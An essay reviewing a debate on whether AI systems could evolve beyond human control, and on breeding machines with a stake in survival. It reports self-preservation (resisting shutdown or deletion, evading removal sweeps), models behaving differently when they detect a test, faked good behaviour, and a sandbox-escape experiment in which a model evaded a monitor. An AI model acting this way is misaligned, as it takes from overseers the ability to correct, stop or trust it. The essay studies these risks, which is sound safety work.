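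The dispute continued in *PNAS*, which had published *Evolvable AI*. In a July 2026 letter, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but said the trio overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that regulators should not wait for certainty when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. Boudry objected in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also do harm, as when governments suspended a Covid vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. These arguments about precaution concern how to act under uncertainty and do not settle what selection currently favours.

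Müller and colleagues argue that a system able to deceive people gains leverage over them, which could help it acquire the ability to reproduce with variation and so lead to an ecosystem scenario. Some language-model agents have already copied themselves to other machines in tests, though Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not arise through evolution.

Boudry replies that models only appear to deceive, partly because they are continuing a story. Real deception, in the biological sense, benefits something with a stake in the outcome. If a moth's wing pattern fools predators, the genes for the pattern become more common. Boudry sees no such feedback for a deployed language model, whose future spread doesn't depend on fooling anyone.

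That is hard to reconcile with Boudry's earlier point that AI labs retrain models that seem to deceive, and so select against deception. If they do, whether a trait carries over to the next version depends partly on whether the developers notice it. This is still feedback, though it is looser than the moth's and acts on successive versions of a product rather than on a running model. It removes only the deception that developers detect.

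### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also object that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if the company that trained it selected for docility, a platform may select for engagement, a criminal for skill at attack, and the market for speed of release. Müller and colleagues consider selection by these different parties closer to ecology than to animal husbandry.

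Boudry argues that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds without any central plan, and often without consciously selecting. Because their preferences differed, the breeds diverged. Differences among users should likewise make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type.

That holds for traits the selectors disagree about, but different selectors can also favour the same trait without meaning to. Suppose one AI assistant in ten stores a user's history in a form that no rival can read. Programmers, lonely people and share traders choose assistants for different reasons, but all of them are slower to leave this kind, so in each round its numbers grow by 10 per cent relative to the others. It will make up just over half of all assistants after 25 rounds and about 93 per cent after 50. People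 made every choice, but the selection for this trait was blind because nobody chose assistants for being hard to leave.

People can also deliberately select agents for avoiding removal, and they will get self-preserving behaviour, much as virus writers did. Boudry says that harm from such systems would come from human intentions, as the harm from cigarettes does. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't change how the systems would behave.

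Selection by many parties is therefore still a form of breeding. It would matter more if copies of AI systems spread without anyone deciding to make or keep them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code, as a sign that AI research is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people chose the programming benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. He likens the system to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics, a comparison he credits to the AI model Claude.

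Boudry seems right about the selection, but people have let the agents produce the variation, so the system is less like ordinary breeding, though still not like evolution in the wild. In terms of Darwinian spaces, it may even be less Darwinian than Tierra, because an intelligent agent directs the changes.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which successors inherit learned improvements, and from agent-directed evolution, in which agents control where to search for improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine combines the first two but still chooses parents by a rule that people wrote. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will at first keep similar control by deciding which systems receive computing power.

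The system would become more like natural selection if agents could change their own scores, or earn money and use it to run more copies of themselves. Avoiding deletion would then help an agent leave more descendants, which it does not do now. An experimenter could check for this change by testing whether the number of copies of each agent still depended on its benchmark score, or had begun to depend on something nobody had chosen to reward.

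### Whether imperfect eradication breeds evasion

Once a system spreads without permission, attempts to remove it become a selection pressure. Müller and colleagues compare these attempts to antibiotics and argue that any imperfect control will select for systems that evade it. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe.

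The antibiotic comparison depends on the rates of copying and deletion, and on variation among the copies. Suppose each unauthorised copy of a program makes four more before a sweep deletes 90 per cent of all copies. Each original copy then leaves an average of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 copies, so the population halves every round. An evasive variant with only a 60 per cent chance of deletion leaves 5 × 0.4 = 2, so its numbers double.

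Whether an evasive variant arises in time depends on how many copies there are. A population that starts at a million and keeps halving makes about 8 million new copies before it dies out. If one in a million is evasive, about eight evasive copies will appear, and at least one of their lines will probably take hold. A population that starts at 1,000 makes only about 8,000 new copies, so the chance that any is evasive is less than 1 in 100. People eradicated smallpox with an imperfect method, and an imperfect sweep can also succeed here if it comes early, while there are few copies.

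Exact copying would never produce the variant, but agents that can revise their own prompts, memories or code might produce it often. A capable agent could also work out how the sweep operates and plan how to evade it. Early removal would then matter more, and the decades of experience with ordinary computer viruses would be less reassuring, because people had to rewrite those viruses to get past each new defence.

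### Whether breeders can see what they select

Developers also try to remove unwanted behaviour from models before release, but they can remove only what they detect. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, say that evaluation will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that developers will judge complex systems by what they do, without understanding how they work inside. Rare failures are easy to miss in such tests. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 1,000 realistic tests have a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing, but ten million uses would produce about 100 failures.

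Boudry grants that this carries some risk but notes that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Dogs probably didn't know which of their actions the breeder was judging, but some AI models can work out which of theirs are being judged.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the report, says that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site iFeng adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that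 evaluators were reading it.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026), discusses figures that come closer to showing how often models act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than just consider it. Anthropic had an investigator examine readings of the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. The readings linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much those choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

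Test recognition in these models differs from playing dead in Avida, which spread through selection and did not require organisms to represent a test. Mythos 5.2 can represent the idea of an evaluation and can presumably apply it to kinds of test that no earlier model has met. It could have learned this from text about AI testing and from general skill at reading a situation, without any earlier model surviving because of it. When it suspects a test, it might also behave exactly as it would otherwise, which Anthropic encourages it to do.

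Selection could still strengthen a model's habit of behaving differently when it recognises a test. Suppose developers train several versions of a model and discard those that misbehave in tests. A version that behaves well everywhere passes, and so does one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. If the second kind is also better at tasks that customers pay for, developers may prefer it without knowing how it behaves outside tests. Ofria's experiment was set up the same way. We can't tell from the 96 per cent figure whether this has happened, because it comes from one model in one test. A better check would measure how successive versions behave with and without signs of a test, and whether the difference grows where developers have relied most on the test to choose between versions.

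Monitoring AI systems in real use would be the equivalent of Ofria's final repair, but AISI found that this is also getting harder. According to iFeng, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models.

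The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Because the researchers asked the model to escape, the experiment measures its ability more than its inclination. The results support Müller and colleagues' claim that more capable systems can be harder to control, while the refusals are some evidence for Boudry's view that a system can be able to do something without being motivated to do it.

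### What to measure

Breeder and ecosystem scenarios are easy to tell apart at the extremes, but regulators need to know when a system is moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that they check an AI system and its surroundings for five properties:

- **Replication:** the system can create new instances of itself without a person.
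- **Heredity:** prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next.
- **Variation:** the system can rewrite, retrain or merge what it passes on.
- **Selection:** some variants do better than others, whether on benchmarks, in the market or at evading removal.
- **Access:** the system can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or other means of affecting the world.

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record which earlier versions each prompt, memory, tool and model came from. Release would depend on conditions such as ensuring that agents don't buy cloud computing independently or deploy new copies unsupervised, and that every variant can be revoked.

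These conditions are easier to audit than "selfishness", but most of them are prohibitions, and Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property would be too much. Regulators could also measure the average number of unauthorised successors that a copy leaves before someone removes it. The population shrinks if this average stays below 1, but if it rises above 1, people have lost control of reproduction, even if every copy is still harmless and obedient.

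Records of which models descend from which could also provide evidence on the wider dispute. Hendrycks's view would gain support if models that resist shutdown or replacement left more successors because of that resistance, and if the trait became more common across competing companies despite efforts to train it out. Migliarini and colleagues asked models about their own replacement and found that some resisted more than others, but nobody has shown that the more resistant models leave more successors.

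Boudry and Friederich's view would gain support if resistance stayed flat or fell as models became more capable, including when the models had no sign that they were being tested. It would also gain support if models adapted by different groups of users kept diverging, with no common drift towards being hard to remove. If the warning about breeding for intelligence is right, more capable models should instead get around controls more often than less capable ones with similar safety training, in ordinary use and without being asked to.

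The clearest sign of an ecosystem scenario would be a population of AI copies that nobody requested, that survived attempts to delete them, and that passed on to later copies whatever had helped them survive. Neither side of the *PNAS* exchange claims that such a population exists.

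## What deliberately breeding AI with something to lose would produce

A few researchers in robotics and cognitive science want to build machines that can perish. They argue that nothing can matter to a machine with nothing to lose, even if it handles information that matters to its users. Nobody designed Tierra or Avida to give their organisms a stake in continuing, and most AI companies would rather their products had none.

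### Proposals for machines that can perish

*Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) builds on Jonas's comparison of a target-seeking torpedo with an animal. Both use feedback to correct their course, but the animal must keep functioning to exist, while the torpedo still exists when its mechanism is off. Froese and Ziemke conclude that a robot needs more than sensors, motors and a built-in measure of good and bad.

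Froese and Ziemke propose two requirements, constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. Constitutive autonomy means that the system's own processes produce and maintain it as a distinct thing. Adaptivity is roughly the ability to correct a drift towards breakdown before it is too late. Without it, no state short of failure would be worse for the system than another. Froese and Ziemke admit that a fully metabolising machine may be impossible to design, and they leave open whether metabolism is the only way to meet the requirements.

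Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether a habit could also count as an autonomous identity. If so, a robot without a metabolism might still have something to lose, such as a pattern of behaviour that lasts only while the robot keeps exercising it. The article extends earlier models of robots that adapt to distorted vision. In Di Paolo's original simulations, an evolutionary algorithm bred neural networks that steered a robot towards a light and kept their own activity within set bounds. Swapping the robot's left and right sensors pushed the activity out of bounds. This triggered changes in the network's connections, and in time some robots approached the light again.

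*Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022) starts from a question Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio asked in 2019, which is whether an agent deserves to be called intelligent if it follows orders so short-sightedly that it endangers itself. A robot might recognise threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time and still do nothing to avoid a bite. Sims wants machines with "self-concern", a tendency to bring about states in which they can keep maintaining themselves. Such a machine would have to wear out and renew itself with energy from its surroundings. It would also need a surface soft enough to register damage as well as touch, and parts that depend on the survival of the whole.

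One of Sims's suggestions is a robot that carries bacteria in fuel cells, as the EcoBots did, and also seeks out places rich in the substances the bacteria eat. The bacteria and the robot would then sustain each other, and the bacteria's concern for themselves might lead to concern in the whole system.

Like Man and Damasio, who favour soft robots that can sense damage to their own bodies, Sims would build the vulnerability in directly. Sims argues that a machine doesn't need to evolve to have self-concern, as long as it does something functionally similar to what living things do. Froese and Ziemke's requirements concern how a system is organised, so either evolution or design could in principle meet them. Di Paolo's simulations did use evolution, but the experimenter defined the score used to select networks, and those that failed did not die from neglecting themselves.

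### Whether selection for survival would create a stake

Breeding for survival alone might well work against these proposals, because selection tends to remove weaknesses. Suppose a rule in a digital world gradually corrupts every program's code, and each program spends a fifth of its processor time on repairs. These programs would be fairly close to precarious. Then a mutant starts keeping its code in a part of memory that the rule doesn't reach. It no longer needs repairs, so it has less to lose, yet it survives better and copies itself 25 per cent faster. By the time a rival's line has doubled ten times, the mutant's has doubled 12.5 times and is between five and six times as large.

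Living things can't escape in this way because all their materials wear out. An experimenter who wanted precarious programs would need a world where decay was equally inescapable, and selection can't create one. Ofria's organisms evolved to behave differently in tests than in ordinary life, and a population under a decay rule would probably evolve to exploit any gap in the rule.

Even if decay were inescapable, programs might not evolve to maintain themselves better. Random bit flips in Tierra didn't have that effect, because programs could copy themselves before they broke. For self-maintenance to spread, the breeder would have to make copying take more resources or make room for copies scarce.

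Once a system really depends on upkeep, selection can improve how it manages that dependence, much as the Khepera robot's network evolved to time its visits to the charger. It therefore makes sense for a designer to build in the vulnerability and let evolution produce some of the behaviour that deals with it.

### Programs that someone can restore

One objection to the idea of breeding AI with something to lose is that a deleted program loses nothing if someone can restore it from a copy. Even a program that is good at avoiding deletion could sit on a disk for years without doing anything to maintain itself.

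One reply is that a backup rarely contains everything. If a robot has been learning for a year and its latest backup is a month old, deleting the robot destroys a month of learning. The size of the loss depends on the age of the backup, so frequent backups would make it very small. The reply also doesn't apply to an Avida organism, which normally learns nothing during its life that a copy of its code would lack.

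Another reply is that the restored program would be a different individual. Most people would still fear death if they knew an exact duplicate would replace them. But a person already has something to lose, and the dispute is about whether the program does.

Making deletion permanent wouldn't give an AI a stake in its survival either. A designer could do this by forbidding backups or by using hardware whose learned settings nobody can read out. But burning the only manuscript of a poem also destroys the poem permanently, and this isn't bad for the poem, because a poem has no point of view.

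A better reply is that what keeps a system going is different from what someone could do after it stops. Even if doctors could revive a dead animal, its metabolism would still have kept it alive before it died. Bacterial spores and dried tardigrades can also survive for years with almost no activity, which is a problem for Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines. So a system with a backup could still have something to lose, although the backup may reduce how much it loses when it is deleted.

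This reply applies only to systems that are precarious, and a Tierran program is a poor candidate. If the reaper and the random bit flips stopped, its code would remain in memory without any effort. A glider in the Game of Life is a better candidate, because it exists at the next step only if its present pattern produces it. Beer and Di Paolo distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility in the glider. But a glider does nothing to avoid destruction. The Avida organisms that played dead did avoid it, although their code needed no upkeep, so breeding for avoidance is not the same as breeding for precariousness.

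### Digital husbandry

Whatever the system has at stake, a breeder has to choose which individuals reproduce and prevent the rest from reproducing. Freely evolving programs do no useful work, so Ray's *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (1995) proposed "digital husbandry", in which natural selection would first produce complex programs and people would then breed the promising ones for particular uses.

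In *Harvest Time*, Ray (1995) describes the second stage, in which digital naturalists would watch wild programs in a network reserve, capture some and take them to breeding farms. Breeders would strengthen the useful abilities and reduce "unruly wild behavior". Some kinds would never become tame but might still be useful, like alligators ranched for their hides. Before a program went to users, the breeders would neuter it so that it couldn't copy itself, and it would run where no mutations occurred.

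The drawback of this order is that the breeders would start with whatever had survived in the wild, including any tricks for avoiding deletion, and could breed out only the unruliness they noticed. It would be safer to let organisms reproduce, from the beginning, only if they accept inspection and shutdown, and to check this in ordinary life as well as in tests. Otherwise the breeders would repeat Ofria's first experiment with more capable organisms.

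Ray also suggested translating the neutered programs into code that ran directly on ordinary computers, to make them faster. That would remove the protection of the virtual machine just as the programs left the reserve, so safety would depend much more on the neutering. Removing a program's own copying code might not be enough, because it might be able to use the computer's file-copying software, as Tierra's parasites used their hosts' copying code.

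Ray wanted to restrict which devices programs still in the reserve could control, since even confined organisms might have interests that conflict with people's. *Containment* adds hard limits on how much each organism could send over the network. If traffic was still too heavy, the system could charge organisms for access, so that they would evolve to use less. This is a clever use of selection to help control them, but it would also favour any organism that found a way to avoid the charge.

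Ray acknowledged that people had very little experience of controlling the evolution of programs that copy themselves. Controlling them is harder than running an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, where the experimenter's software makes all the copies and can stop making them.

### Control of reproduction in robots

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) proposes keeping that advantage for physical robots by having them reproduce only at a central facility. The facility could limit births per day, test each newborn before release and shut down reproduction altogether with a "kill switch". Because a robot's inherited plan is digital, staff could also inspect it and destroy it before building the robot.

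The proposal includes safeguards in case these measures stop working. Robots might evolve to stop sharing data about what they do, so each would carry a recorder like the ones in aircraft. They are very unlikely to find a way to reproduce elsewhere, but as a precaution people could make them depend on an ingredient and control its supply. Goals that designers gave the first generation could disappear in later ones, so the facility would have to check every newborn for them.

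Testing each newborn against its parents would miss slow changes. Suppose the facility rejects any robot that takes over 5 per cent longer than its parents to stop on command, and each generation takes 2 per cent longer than the last. Every robot would pass, but after 50 generations the robots would take about 2.7 times as long to stop as the founders did (1.02^50 ≈ 2.7). A record of ancestry would let the breeder compare each robot with its distant ancestors. It would also show which relatives to recall if one robot turned out to be dangerous.

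Robots could avoid deletion without appearing to resist it. Eiben and colleagues point out that they could evolve big eyes, appealing sounds or other features that people like. An owner might then give such a robot extra energy or refuse to use its kill switch, even though the switch still worked, and the robot's line would spread.

### The trade-off between stakes and correction

If a breeder succeeded in giving a machine a real stake, then the more its continued existence mattered to it, the more reason it would have to resist correction. It might hide its immediate goals, much as some animals feign death, or it might compete with people for resources. Sims asks how designers could prevent this without undermining the self-concern they had set out to create, but does not offer a solution.

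Omohundro's chess robot poses a similar problem, but its reason to survive comes from its task, which its owners could in principle change. The kind of stake Froese and Ziemke want comes from how the machine is built, and removing it would remove what, in their view, made the machine worth building.

However, having something to lose doesn't by itself make a machine resist correction. On the enactive view, a bacterium has something to lose, but it can't recognise a plan to sterilise its dish. Self-concern in Sims's sense doesn't require beliefs, desires or self-awareness. To resist correction deliberately, a machine would also need to foresee what the correction would do and have some way to prevent it. A simple robot with a stake in its own survival might therefore be easy to control, but the same stake could make a capable planner dangerous.

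A robot that had to maintain its own body might resist some corrections more than others. It might have no reason to resist a repair, or a software change that helped it last longer, but it would have a much stronger reason to resist permanent shutdown.

A precarious machine, one whose own activity keeps it in existence, would be harder to correct than an ordinary one even if it never resisted. Engineers can stop an ordinary program, examine it for a month and start it again. Stopping a precarious machine would start its breakdown, so they would have to provide something like life support during the inspection or risk destroying what they were trying to repair. They might also hesitate to act, which would give faults more time to do harm.

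### Machines that depend on people

The dilemma looks less severe if the machine can survive only by cooperating with people. Sims's idea of parts with a common fate suggests how this might work. The cells of a body depend on the whole, and many of them die when signalled to, for the body's benefit. Selection can favour this because the cells share nearly all their genes. A breeder could try to arrange something similar for machines.

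Suppose a breeder keeps families of ten identical programs and tries to shut down one member of each family per generation. If that program accepts, the breeder copies each of the other nine twice, so the family has 18 successors. If the program secretly avoids shutdown, the breeder copies all ten twice, for 20 successors. If the breeder catches the program resisting, it deletes the whole family. Resistance produces more successors on average only when the chance of being caught is below 10 per cent, since 20 × 0.9 = 18. Fairly weak monitoring would therefore be enough to make programs that accept their own shutdown more common.

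Selecting for acceptance of shutdown stops working when the breeder wants to end the whole line. A family that accepts this leaves no successors, so selection can't favour accepting it, and only families that escape will remain. Simple programs might still accept shutdown, since the habit that made each member accept it would operate as usual. A program that could plan might recognise that this time no relatives would survive it.

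Planning also changes the effects of depending on people. A machine that needs people's approval has a reason to behave well, but the same need gives it a reason to fake good behavior. If it needs an ingredient that people control, it has a reason to keep them supplying it, but also a reason to take control of the supply. Dogs are a reassuring precedent partly because they can't take control of the things they need from people.

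So the dilemma could have exceptions. Breeding could plausibly produce machines that have a stake and accept routine correction, as long as most corrections leave them or their relatives running and people actually control what they need. Breeding is much less likely to make a capable planner accept the permanent end of everything it has a stake in. These are predictions, because nobody has bred a machine that clearly has such a stake. The cautious course would be to keep early attempts simple and avoid giving a machine with a real stake either planning skill or access to the means of copying itself.

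### Whether culling could wrong the organisms

Culling would matter morally for an organism's own sake only if deletion harmed it. The most familiar reason to think it would is that the organism can feel. Sims asks whether an intrinsic concern for continuing might be enough without consciousness, which is a more controversial standard. Eiben and colleagues suggest that people may feel obligations to robots because they reproduce and evolved, but influenza viruses also reproduce and evolve, so those traits alone don't show that something can be harmed. Froese and Ziemke concede that a precarious existence doesn't explain why there should be any experience at all. The organisms in Tierra and Avida give no sign of feeling and don't maintain themselves in the relevant sense, so culling them is probably harmless. Later organisms could be harder to judge, since Ray expected any sentient digital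 beings to be so alien that people might not recognise them. Digital organisms can also die in enormous numbers, so if each death mattered even slightly, a breeder could do a great deal of harm before anyone noticed.
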